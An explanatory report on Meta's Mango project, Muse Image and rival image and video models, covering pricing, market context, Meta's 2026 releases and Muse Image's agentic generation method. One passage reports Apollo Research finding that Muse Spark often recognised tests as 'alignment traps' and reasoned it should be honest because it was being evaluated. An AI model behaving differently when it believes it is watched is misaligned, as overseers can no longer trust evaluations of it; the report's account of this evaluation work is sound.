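Developers can also reach the model through other platforms. Runware's *Muse Image* offers it with up to ten reference pictures per request and output up to 2K, about 2,000 pixels on a side. They can choose from eight pairs of image dimensions, adjust how much the model reasons, and turn its web search, image search and coding tools on or off. They cannot set a seed, the number that fixes the random starting point in many image generators and lets users reproduce a picture.

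At a cent per image, Meta would have to sell a huge number of images to affect its finances. It would need to sell 100 million to bring in one million dollars, and more than 5 billion every three months to bring in a tenth of a percent of its quarterly revenue. It is also unclear from the price whether Meta makes a profit on each image, because it may be charging little to attract developers during the preview.

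The sales make more sense as part of a larger plan to sell access to Meta's models, and possibly raw computing power, through a cloud service, which would help Meta earn money from its data centres and expensive AI chips. TNW's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* describes this plan and notes that Meta still needed more computing power and had recently signed deals for it with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Every image Meta generates for an outside customer therefore uses capacity that its own apps could use. The image model makes the cloud service more attractive to developers who want text and pictures from one supplier, but the service would have to compete with Google and Amazon, which have sold cloud computing for many years.

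## Which rival models was Mango meant to compete with?

Mango's two most obvious rivals in image generation were Google's Nano Banana Pro, released four weeks before Wang told Meta's staff about Mango, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, released two days before. The Decoder named both in its article on Mango. The Business Standard also listed Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora and Adobe's Firefly. Both outlets chose these rivals themselves and didn't attribute them to Wang.

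### The market on 18 December 2025

| Product | Company | Release date | Where people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (images) | Google | 20 November 2025 | Gemini app, Search, Google's office software, Adobe, Figma |
| GPT Image 1.5 (images) | OpenAI | 16 December 2025 | ChatGPT |
| Midjourney V7 (images) | Midjourney | April 2025 | Its own website and the chat service Discord |
| Seedream 4.5 (images) | ByteDance | December 2025 | ByteDance's creative apps |
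| Veo 3.1 (video) | Google | 15 October 2025 | Flow, Gemini app |
| Sora 2 (video) | OpenAI | 30 September 2025 | Sora app and website |
| Kling 2.6 (video) | Kuaishou | December 2025 | Kling's own app and website |
| Wan 2.6 (video) | Alibaba | December 2025 | Wan's website |

Google, OpenAI and the three Chinese companies also sold outside developers access through an API.

Nano Banana Pro was much better than the original Nano Banana, from August 2025, at putting legible text in a picture. It could translate the words on a drinks can into French without changing the design. It also offered resolutions of up to 4K, or about 4,000 pixels on a side. Fortin and Raisinghani write in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* that it could blend up to 14 source images, keep up to five people recognisable, and look up facts with Google Search before drawing a map or a diagram.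 But it was slower and more expensive than the original. Developers paid about 13 cents for a standard picture and 24 cents for one in 4K, and Google advised them to stay with the older model for fast, cheap work.

Google put Nano Banana Pro into software that people already used. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro in Slides, Vids, Gemini app, and NotebookLM* (2025) describes a button in Slides, its presentation program, that redesigns a slide based on its content. People could also use the model for free in the Gemini app. After a certain number of images, the app switched them back to the original Nano Banana, according to Google's *Here’s where you can use Nano Banana Pro*.

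OpenAI concentrated on editing. Earlier versions of its model tended to change parts of a photo that the user wanted to keep, such as a face or the lighting. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) says that GPT Image 1.5 preserved these details more reliably, worked up to four times as fast, and cost developers 20 percent less. The model began rolling out to all ChatGPT users on the day of the announcement. Most also got a new section of the app where they could pick a ready-made style without writing a prompt, but business customers had to wait for it.

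Midjourney sold subscriptions mainly to people who cared about visual style. Its V7 model drew hands and textures more convincingly than its predecessor and added a fast, cheap draft mode. In June 2025 the company released its first video model, which turns a still picture into a clip of about five seconds. Among the Chinese models, Seedream 4.5 was better than earlier versions at combining several reference pictures and rendering small text. Kling 2.6 was the first Kling model to generate sound and picture together, and Wan 2.6 could generate a story with several shots in a clip of up to 15 seconds.

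Sound had become a standard feature of video models that year. Veo 3 had it in May, and Veo 3.1 produced richer sound and followed prompts more closely. Google also extended sound to the editing features in Flow, its filmmaking tool. One of these features lengthens a video to a minute or more by generating each new clip from the last second of the previous one. People had made more than 275 million videos in Flow in five months, according to *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025).

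Sora 2 added speech and sound effects, which the original Sora lacked, and it handled physics better. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) gives the example of a missed basketball shot. In older models the ball might jump into the hoop anyway, because the prompt asked for a basket, while in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI released the model through a social app, also called Sora, which was at first available only by invitation on iPhones in the United States and Canada. Users who recorded a short video of themselves could appear in their own and their friends' videos. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that OpenAI was trying to repeat the success of ChatGPT's image tool, which people loved for making pictures of themselves and their families.

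### Image tools and the growth of ChatGPT and Gemini

That success began in March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. More than 130 million people made over 700 million pictures in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Many users turned photos into scenes in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Altman said that ChatGPT gained a million users in one hour on the Monday after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported. In 2022, ChatGPT had taken five days to reach its first million.

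The image tool almost certainly caused that surge, since nothing else about ChatGPT had changed enough to explain it. The total number of new users it brought is less certain. Willison put the figure at 100 million in the first week, but OpenAI's figure of 130 million is for everyone who made a picture, including existing users.

The evidence for Gemini is weaker. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) gives 90 million monthly users in October 2024, 350 million in March 2025 and 650 million in October 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025) adds 450 million for July. Gemini therefore gained about 25 million users a month between March and July, and about 67 million a month between July and October, when Nano Banana came out. But it had also gained about 52 million a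 month between October 2024 and March 2025, before Nano Banana existed.

Google credited Nano Banana with 23 million new users in September. That is about 12% of the 200 million users Gemini gained between July and October, though Google published the number only weeks after the release, so the final total was probably higher. The rest of the growth merely coincided with the new tool. Storyboard18 wrote that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attributed the growth partly to Nano Banana. In his published prepared remarks, Pichai (2025) called it a "viral sensation" but did not say that it had caused the growth.

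Nano Banana Pro's effect is even harder to isolate, because Google released it in the same week as Gemini 3, the language model it is built on. On the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai credited Gemini 3 for the company's momentum at the end of the year.

In *Image Model Updates Drive 6.5x More AI App Downloads*, Appfigures, a company that estimates app downloads and sales, compares each app's downloads in the 28 days after a release with its usual level. ChatGPT's image generator added more downloads than GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 did. Nano Banana raised Gemini's downloads to more than four times their previous level. Appfigures suggests that a generated picture is easier to show to friends than an improvement in a chatbot's answers, which is hard to see in a screenshot.

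The word "drive" in that title is too strong for some of these cases. PetaPixel's *Images, Not Chatbots, Drive Downloads for AI Apps* (2026) also uses it in the headline, but the article describes a correlation. Comparing downloads before and after a release cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effects of an advertising campaign, the start of the school year or another feature released in the same month.

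More downloads did not always bring more money. Nano Banana prompted over 22 million downloads of the Gemini app but only about $181,000 in spending there over the same 28 days, less than one cent per download. ChatGPT's image generator brought in about $70 million, according to the Appfigures estimates in Dataconomy. These figures cover only purchases in phone apps and exclude subscriptions bought on a website. Even so, the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real difference between the companies, since OpenAI had a popular subscription to sell to new users while Google gave most of its new users what they wanted for free.

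The Meta AI app gained about 2.6 million extra downloads in the four weeks after Vibes launched, but no meaningful revenue. Download figures cannot show whether these people kept using the app, which matters more to Meta than in-app sales.

### New models in 2026

By the time Meta released Muse Image in July 2026, most of the rival models from December had successors. In February, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0. It accepts text, pictures, video clips and sound in the same prompt, so a user can take a character from a photo and a camera movement from a film. Clips with famous actors and film characters spread within days, and Disney and other studios accused ByteDance of copyright infringement. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards.

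In the same month, Google released Nano Banana 2, a faster and cheaper model with much of the Pro model's ability to handle text and factual subjects. Elon Musk's xAI was developing Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos with sound inside the Grok chatbot and on Musk's social network, X. In early 2026, people used Grok to undress women in photos posted on X, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Meta soon faced its own dispute over turning people's public photos into AI pictures.

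OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, known to developers as GPT Image 2, on 21 April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That’s Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to win over professionals. Its "thinking" mode can search the web, plan a layout and produce a set of matching pictures, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). OpenAI would not say whether the model is diffusion-based, token-based or a hybrid when The Next Web asked for *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026), so Meta's silence about Muse Image's design is not unusual.

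GPT Image 2 was also the closest model to Muse Image in method. According to The Decoder's *Muse Image is technically impressive*, both work as agents that use tools and improve their own drafts. OpenAI released a model that works this way eleven weeks before Meta did, although Meta must have been working on its own version by then.

For video, Google started a new model family called Gemini Omni. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* presents it as a way to "create anything from anything", starting with video, and says it combines Gemini's reasoning with media generation. Google still lists Veo separately, as a specialised model for cinematic video. *Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Nano Banana 2 Lite* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Google gave developers access to the first Omni model, Gemini Omni Flash, on 30 June, together with a cheaper image model, Nano Banana 2 Lite. Meta previewed Muse Video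 one week later.

Google then updated Omni Flash twice in just over four months. In August, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) announced version 1.1, which gave developers more control over the video. Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. It can generate and edit 15-second clips and costs 30 percent less, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

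OpenAI updated its image model just as quickly. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on 8 September, reports waiting times up to 50 percent shorter than with Images 2.0 and edits that hold up better over a long conversation. Users can also draw a rough sketch for the model to complete, or share a picture with its prompt so that a friend can make another version, much as people remix each other's videos in Vibes. Images 2.6 followed eight weeks later with faster generation and short looping GIFs. Weekly output grew from more than 3 billion pictures to 4 billion between the two announcements, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The later figure is almost six times that of the first week in March 2025, although the newer totals also include pictures made through the API.

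As the models improved, it became harder to name a best one. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared the two models on four tests and found that neither won all of them and that one could cost twice as much as the other. In *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete*, Schwartz (2026) gave Meta's new generator and two rivals the same five prompts and judged that the latest models were closer than ever. A company that enters this market late can match its rivals' quality and still give people little reason to switch.

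### The end of Sora

Sora was still near the height of its popularity when Wang described Mango. Its monthly downloads had peaked at about 3.33 million in November 2025, according to ProPakistani (2026). On 24 March 2026, less than six months after the app's launch, OpenAI announced that it would close it. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the API.

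The farewell message gave no reason, but a spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the company was narrowing its focus as demand for computing grew. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it. OpenAI wanted to spend its money and chips on products for businesses, where Anthropic and Google were strong competitors. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) linked the decision to a possible stock market listing, before which OpenAI would cut unprofitable products first.

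These explanations fit together. A video takes far more computing than a picture, and at launch OpenAI's only plan to earn money from Sora was to eventually charge for extra videos when demand was high. With downloads falling, it had little prospect of covering the cost through advertising.

Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let Sora users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, but the investment fell through before any money changed hands. Since the agreement was largely about Sora, the deal's collapse was more likely a result of Sora's closure than the cause. Sora's realistic fakes had also alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports, but OpenAI did not give this as a reason for the closure.

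OpenAI also told Axios that ChatGPT would not support video generation, and the Sora researchers turned to simulating the physical world for robotics. One of the rivals named in coverage of Mango had thus left the consumer video market more than two months before Meta previewed Muse Video. This left Meta with one fewer competitor, but it was also a warning, because Sora, like Vibes, had been free, social and built for short videos.

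### A separate app, a chatbot, a professional tool or a social network

With Sora, OpenAI tried to build a new social network around a video model. It wanted the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram get from short videos, according to Michigan Public. But a new network has to draw people away from the ones their friends already use, and Sora's users soon tired of the novelty of its videos. Midjourney shows that a separate service can survive if its users pay, but OpenAI had to cover the cost of Sora's free videos while the audience shrank.

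An image generator inside a chatbot doesn't need its own audience. Some people try the chatbot to make images and then keep using it for work or homework, and a company can sell them one subscription that covers everything. ChatGPT's estimated $70 million in four weeks is the best evidence that this approach works, while Gemini's experience shows that it depends on how much the company offers for free. The chatbot also improves the images, because its language model can interpret vague requests and use the instructions from earlier edits.

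Professionals spend more per person but are less loyal. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports on a test in which 13 production professionals compared leading models. They preferred GPT Image 2 for precise commercial work, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing, Nano Banana 2 for quick revisions, and two versions of FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs, Meta's supplier, for rough ideas and detailed finishing. Everypixel, which published the test, sells image generation itself and may benefit from the conclusion that customers need several models. But Adobe has acted on the same idea by offering Nano Banana Pro in its software alongside its own Firefly. In this market, a company can earn money from the tools around a competitor's model.

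Meta puts the generator in the apps where people already talk to their friends and post pictures. The Business Standard thought this large audience was Meta's main advantage, and noted that people used Meta's assistant more because it was in the apps' search bar than because it was good. Meta's advertisers are on the same platforms. OpenAI, Midjourney and Adobe have no comparable social networks.

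Some other rivals have large platforms of their own. ByteDance owns TikTok and the video editor CapCut, xAI has X, and Google has YouTube and a huge advertising business. None of them has Meta's combination of private messaging on a global scale, networks of friends and family, and public photo sharing. That combination suits pictures that people make for each other, which Willison saw as the main attraction of ChatGPT's image tool. It also raises the risk of harm, since the people in the photos may not want to appear in AI pictures.

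Meta's competitors have several advantages over it. Google can place a generator in Search and in office software, where people need charts, slides and diagrams. It also designs its own AI chips and has enough of them to offer Anthropic access to up to a million, while Meta has had to rent computing power from Google. OpenAI has a chatbot that people seek out and pay for, and Adobe has the programs in which designers finish their work. In July 2026, Meta could show only a preview of its video model, while Google was already selling access to two families of video models.

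## What happened between the report and the release in July 2026?

On 21 January 2026, five weeks after Wang told Meta's staff about Mango and Avocado, Andrew Bosworth said in Davos that MSL had delivered its first models internally, without naming them. Dastin (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month*, quotes him calling them "very good" after less than six months of work. But Bosworth also said that the technology was not finished and that, in general, there was "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training", the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into something people can use. "Delivered" therefore probably meant that Meta's engineers had models to work on, not that a product was ready. If Mango was one of these models, it took another five and a half months to reach the public.

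Later that month, Zuckerberg told investors he expected the lab's first model to be "good but, more importantly, show the rapid trajectory we're on", according to The American Bazaar. Meta also announced capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, so investors had good reason to watch what the lab released.

### Avocado's delay

On 12 March the New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had postponed Avocado from mid-March to at least May. The Decoder summarized the report in *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. In internal tests, Avocado trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing. It beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not the newer Gemini 3.0. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had not reached a decision.

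Reuters's own source also placed Avocado between the two Gemini models and expected it in May or June. But The Information had reported in February that Avocado outperformed Meta's previous models and some older competitors, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Avocado Delay Puts $135 Billion AI Bet Under Scrutiny*. Meta responded to news of the delay by saying updates were coming "very soon".

The reported delay affected only Avocado. The Decoder gives no date for Mango and reports that Meta had already planned another model, code-named Watermelon.

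Meta reorganised its AI work again that month, creating an applied engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president who had worked on virtual and augmented reality. Saba reported to Bosworth, not Wang. According to an internal memo, the group's task was to build a "data engine" to improve Meta's models faster. Many observers thought Zuckerberg wanted a fallback in case Wang's longer-term research took too long to produce useful products.

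### Muse Spark

On 6 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta was about to release the first models developed under Wang. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026) said that Avocado and Mango were both in development and due that year. This is only weak evidence of Mango's progress, because SiliconANGLE was summarizing the Axios article, which uses neither code name. SiliconANGLE probably took the names from earlier coverage.

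Meta released Muse Spark two days later, on 8 April. This was about three weeks after Avocado's original mid-March date and about three weeks before the earliest date in the New York Times report. The sources may have been too pessimistic, or Meta may have decided to release a smaller model first. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design" and said larger models were in development.

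Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model. MSL had spent nine months rebuilding how Meta trains its models, and Meta said it could now match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the published results as competitive but not dominant. Muse Spark scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, while the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent. It came first on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult medical questions, with 42.8 percent.

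Kahn had reason to want independent tests because Meta had admitted that some of Llama 4's published scores came from specialised versions it never released. Muse Spark placed fourth in an early outside ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta was competitive again but not in the lead.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception in AI systems, tested Muse Spark before release and found that it recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should be honest because someone was evaluating it. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Meta's own follow-up found initial signs that this awareness affected results in a small subset of tests, none of them related to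 dangerous capabilities, and the company released the model. Meta reported no comparable evaluation in its launch post for Muse Image.

### Was Muse Spark Avocado?

eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* (2026) says that Muse Spark was originally code-named Avocado. Meta did not use the old name in either of its launch posts, but the circumstances support the identification. Muse Spark was a language model, it was the new lab's first release, and it arrived in the half-year Wang had given for Avocado.

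Muse Spark's weaknesses also match Avocado's. Avocado had reportedly done poorly on programming in the March tests, and Meta listed "coding workflows" among Muse Spark's remaining gaps. Wang had made coding the priority for Avocado, but Muse Spark is more likely to have been Avocado, with that goal not yet met, than a different model. "Avocado" could also have been the name of a wider project that included some of the larger models.

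On 12 May, Meta began extending Muse Spark to more of its apps and to its smart glasses. It also announced that the Meta AI app could generate images during a spoken conversation. As far as the evidence shows, this was not an early release of Mango, since Quartz reported that outside suppliers handled image generation in Meta AI until July. Sources disagree about whether Muse Spark could produce pictures itself. Kahn wrote that it could, while *Life After Llama* lists text as its only output. If Muse Spark produced only text, a user who asked it for a picture in May could have received one from another company's generator.

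### The launch on 7 July

On 7 July, Meta called Muse Image and Muse Video "the first media generation models developed by Meta Superintelligence Labs". The direct evidence that Muse Image was Mango comes from Jonathan Vanian's launch report for CNBC. Quartz repeated this and credited CNBC, so the two articles count as one source. Quartz did not explain how CNBC knew, but CNBC had reported on Avocado before the Journal's December article and evidently had good sources on Meta's AI plans.

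Meta's description of the models as MSL's first also rules out an earlier release of Mango as some other MSL image generator. Muse Image came from MSL, generated images, which was half of what Wang had described, and appeared almost exactly when he had said Mango would. It very likely came out of the Mango project, but it may not be the same trained model Wang had in mind in December, since a lab can restart training or replace a model without changing the project's name.

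The evidence that Mango became Muse Video is less direct, because CNBC's identification, as Quartz relays it, covers only Muse Image. The link to Muse Video depends on Wang's description of Mango as a model for both images and video, and on the pretraining base that Muse Image and Muse Video share. The simplest explanation is that Mango was a single project that produced a shared base and then two finished models. But Meta could also have used "Mango" for the image model alone and reused its base for a video model with another name.

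Muse Spark came out almost twelve weeks before the half-year deadline in Wang's plan. Muse Image missed the deadline by seven days, a minor delay. The Instagram Stories features were at first available only in the United States.

The lack of video was a more serious shortfall than the image model's one-week delay. Wang had described a model for images and video, but on 7 July the public could use only the image half. Meta said Muse Video was "coming soon", without giving a date, and TNW expected it in the coming months.

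Meta also released an update to Muse Spark, which Weiss (2026) covered in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* on 9 July, two days after the image launch.

### Who led the work

Wang had overall responsibility as head of MSL, but Meta credited the launch post to the whole lab and named no individual researchers. The best evidence of who ran the project is *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026), published the day after the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). It reported that Jiahui Yu had led the team behind Muse Image. The start of the headline translates roughly as "Jiahui Yu hands in his exam paper".

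Yu's background at OpenAI and Google makes the report plausible, but Meta did not confirm it in the launch post. QbitAI described Yu as the leader of Muse Image, which does not establish who led Muse Video.

Zuckerberg also named image specialists such as Huiwen Chang in his June 2025 memo, but their backgrounds don't show that they worked on a particular model.

### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a company publishes them, people can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Otherwise, they can use it only through the company's apps or approved services. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, which made it the largest American company to let others modify its most advanced models.

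Muse Spark broke with this practice. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use it, through a private preview. Kahn pointed out that this made it even more restricted than rivals' paid models, which any developer could buy access to.

Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta still planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, after checking that they did not create new safety risks. It would keep some components private, and Wang had indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. According to Axios, Wang wanted developers to have an open model made in the United States, and he saw OpenAI and Anthropic as increasingly focused on governments and businesses. On the day Muse Spark came out, Zuckerberg promised "new open source models" in the Muse family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public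 model, Muse Spark* (2026).

SiliconANGLE suggested that Meta could make an open version less capable than the closed one by reducing the number of parameters, skipping some of the later training, or removing some of the specialised networks that make up a large model. SiliconANGLE also presumed that both Mango and Avocado would have open versions, although Axios had not named the models.

The first open model, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to the model-hosting site Hugging Face (2026), Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Zuckerberg used the release to argue that American policy was holding back open models. Reuters' *Meta launches new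 AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were leading in open models, with systems that rivalled the top American ones.

A much larger model followed on 15 October. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two top-end Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. Its licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Many developers can use the model for free, but Meta limits commercial use. Meta also gave the model extra safety training, because a company can block a dangerous request on its own servers but has little control over a copy running on someone else's computer.

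Neither of these models is an open version of Muse Image. Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and for long tasks with many steps, and did not announce image generation for it. Meta calls the model "natively multimodal", but that term also applies to models that can take images as input but not generate them.

Meta does not appear to have published the weights of Muse Image. The launch post contains no download, and Meta offers the model to developers through its Model API, which provides only the images it generates. An unannounced release is possible but unlikely, since Meta heavily publicised both of its open language models.

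Meta gave no reason in the launch post for keeping Muse Image closed. Safety may be one reason. Someone with a private copy could try to remove its safeguards and make fake pictures of real people, and could avoid the invisible watermark that Meta adds to pictures made in its app. Commercial motives are just as plausible, because Meta charges for heavy use and for API access.

Whatever the reason, outside researchers cannot inspect the model to settle which type of generator it is.

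## How does Muse Image produce a picture?

Meta keeps the weights private, so the main evidence of how Muse Image works is the company's description, the examples in its launch post, and the settings that resellers offer developers. According to these sources, the model works by agentic image generation, in which it plans a picture, uses tools such as web search, makes a draft, and revises it before delivering the result. A conventional generator goes straight from the prompt to the finished picture.

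*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, ranks such systems by how much of the process the controlling model can change. The simplest only prepare a better prompt or layout for a fixed generator. More capable systems choose which operation to run, such as generating a new picture or editing an old one. Others look at the result and use it to choose their next step, and a few apply what they learned in one task to later ones. Meta says Muse Image can change its next step after seeing a draft, but does not mention any learning between tasks.

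### Reading the request and planning the layout

Muse Image starts by processing the whole request and planning the layout. On its developer website, Meta calls it a reasoning model that does this planning before drawing. Runware's *Prompting Muse Image* advises customers to write the kind of brief they would give a photographer, because the model fills in anything they leave out. If two instructions contradict each other, it follows one without alerting the user.

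Developers can set the amount of reasoning to high (the default) or low. Runware tried both on a prompt for an overhead photograph of nine pieces of fitness equipment, evenly spaced and each in a stated position. At the high setting, the spacing and alignment matched the request. At the low setting, the objects were just as well drawn but more loosely arranged.

This is only one pair of pictures from a model that never produces the same picture twice, and Runware recommends comparing several. According to Pika, another company that offers the model, the high setting refines a picture over several passes, while the low setting returns it after one. The better spacing could come from a better plan, from the extra passes, or from both.

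### Meta's QR-code poster, step by step

One example in the launch post is an illustration, in the style of manhwa (Korean comics), of a young woman scanning a QR code on a poster at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference. Meta published the status messages that Muse Image displayed as it worked, which show the order of its steps.

Muse Image first planned a landscape picture in the requested style and noted that the QR code had to be accurate. No web search appears in the messages, probably because the request already contained what the model needed. The model then wrote and ran code to generate a QR code for Meta's AI website, https://meta.ai, and opened the file to confirm that the QR code scanned.

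Muse Image then drew the scene, with the woman, the poster and the conference in the background. In this draft, the woman was looking at the QR code instead of her phone. Since most of the picture was right, Muse Image edited the draft instead of starting again. It changed her gaze, pose and expression, and tried to keep the style, background and code the same.

The status messages are short summaries that leave out the code the model ran and the result of the scanning check, so they are better evidence of the order of the work than of how carefully the model did each part.

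### Why a QR code needs code

A QR code is a grid of black and white squares called modules. A fixed procedure converts the web address into ones and zeros, calculates data for correcting errors, and arranges everything on the grid. With the lowest level of error correction, the 15-character address in Meta's example fits into the smallest standard QR code, which has 21 by 21 modules. Changing one letter of the address changes many of the modules.

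An image generator learns that QR codes usually have large squares in three corners and a speckled pattern of small squares, called modules, between them. But the pattern looks random, so the generator can't infer the right modules from how QR codes usually look. Eight modules store one byte of data, so a generator that guesses each module has a 1 in 256 chance of getting a byte right. Error correction can't correct this many errors, because even at its strongest setting it repairs only about 30 percent of the bytes.

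An ordinary program calculates every module exactly, which gives the image model a correct pattern to copy. Error correction can repair a few modules that come out blurred or misshapen.

Meta describes this as conditioning on a rendered figure, meaning that the image model uses the program's output as a reference while drawing. This suggests that Muse Image redraws the code as part of the picture, though the launch post does not rule out pasting it in. Redrawing could damage the code after the model has checked it. In Meta's example, the check came before the drawing, and no later message mentions scanning the finished poster.

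Runware's *Building infographics and charts with Muse Image* tells customers to scan every finished picture themselves. It recommends short web addresses, because long ones need more and smaller modules. It also recommends a clear white margin, which scanners use to find the code. Colour gradients, rounded modules and a logo in the middle make a code harder to scan.

Charts have the same problem as QR codes, although a wrong chart is harder to notice. Runware ran the same bar chart prompt with and without the code tool. The values for January and June were 1,240 and 3,120, so the June bar should be about two and a half times as tall. It was with the tool on, but without the tool the bars rose in even steps that did not match the correct numbers printed above them. Runware sells access to the model and chose the example, but the reason for the difference is clear, because the model calculated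 the bar heights only when it used the code tool.

Meta's post also includes a poster of two fractals, which are geometric patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales. Code calculated the shapes, and the image model added the colours, labels and layout of mid-century Swiss design. *GenClaw* (2026) describes a research system that divides the work in a similar way, with a language model writing code for the composition and lettering and an image model adding texture and realistic light. An earlier system, CoCo, used one model for both the code and the final picture, which *GenClaw* describes as a weakness on complex tasks. Meta has not disclosed whether Muse Image uses one model for both steps or separate models.

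Muse Image runs code for only some pictures. Runware describes the tool as optional for the model and suggests turning it off for decorative graphics without data, because a drawn line can look better than a plotted one. A model has to learn when a tool is worth using. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) mentions an earlier method, AdaTooler-V, which adjusts the reward during training so that the model uses visual tools only when they bring a measurable benefit. Meta may have done something similar, but it has not described its rewards in that much detail.

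### Searching for facts and reference pictures

Image models rely on what they learned during training, so they can be wrong about anything recent or obscure. Muse Image can search the web for facts and, with a separate tool, for pictures of real places and products. Runware found that naming a specific district in a prompt makes the result more accurate, because it gives the image search something definite to look for.

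To make an infographic about how the Moon formed, Muse Image looked up scientific diagrams and facts about the giant impact hypothesis, the theory that the Moon formed after a smaller planet struck the young Earth. It planned six panels, wrote a detailed prompt with a label for each stage, and produced the picture. In another example, a user uploaded a photo of a bedroom and asked for vintage furniture. The system searched Facebook Marketplace listings around San Francisco and redecorated the room with six of the listed items.

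Meta reports that in an internal test of the model with and without search, people preferred the pictures made with search, especially for prompts about current events and other real-world facts. Even with search, the model can choose a poor source or copy a correct label wrongly into the picture. Runware recommends turning web search off when customers supply their own figures, so that the model does not try to reconcile them with numbers it finds online.

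Meta trained Muse Image to search when this was still a new idea for image systems. *Gen-Searcher*, a paper published in March 2026, four months before Meta released Muse Image, describes reinforcement learning for this purpose as unexplored.

### What Muse Spark contributes

Muse Spark, Meta's language model, accepts images and speech as well as text, according to *Life After Llama*. It can therefore take a picture as input and write code or instructions, while Muse Image generates images.

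The clearest examples of the two models working together are projects that need more than one picture. To make an animated fight scene, the system drew two fighters in a martial arts hall, then generated each new frame by changing their poses while keeping the room, lighting and clothes the same. For a version of the puzzle game 2048 featuring a user's cat, the system drew the cat at different ages, from newborn kitten to old cat. It converted six pictures into text that a web page can contain, put them into the game's code, and checked the controls, scoring and animations against a list. Deutscher explains that Muse Image can use Muse Spark when a request needs more coding ability than Muse Image has.

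It is less clear how much Muse Spark does for a single picture. Muse Image has its own coding and search tools, which developers can use without calling Muse Spark separately, but Meta could be running Muse Spark internally. In the Moon example, one status message refers to writing a prompt "for the image generator". This could mean that a language model was giving instructions to a separate image model, or that a single model wrote itself a description before drawing.

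### Self-refinement and reinforcement learning

Meta calls the revision of drafts self-refinement. Muse Image edits the draft if a small detail is wrong, starts again if large parts are wrong, and can use a tool if a fact is missing. In one example, it made a magazine page with a mathematical proof, but the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n was missing its division sign. Muse Image found the error, corrected the formula to n(n + 1) / 2, and checked the surrounding text.

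Meta says it did not design this behaviour. According to the launch post, the behaviour emerged during reinforcement learning because revised pictures were better and so earned a higher reward.

This could happen even if the reward depends only on the finished picture. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolArtist*, describe a research model that reasons, searches, draws and revises, and they published their training method. The model makes several attempts at the same request, and training compares the reward for each attempt with the others in its group:

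advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

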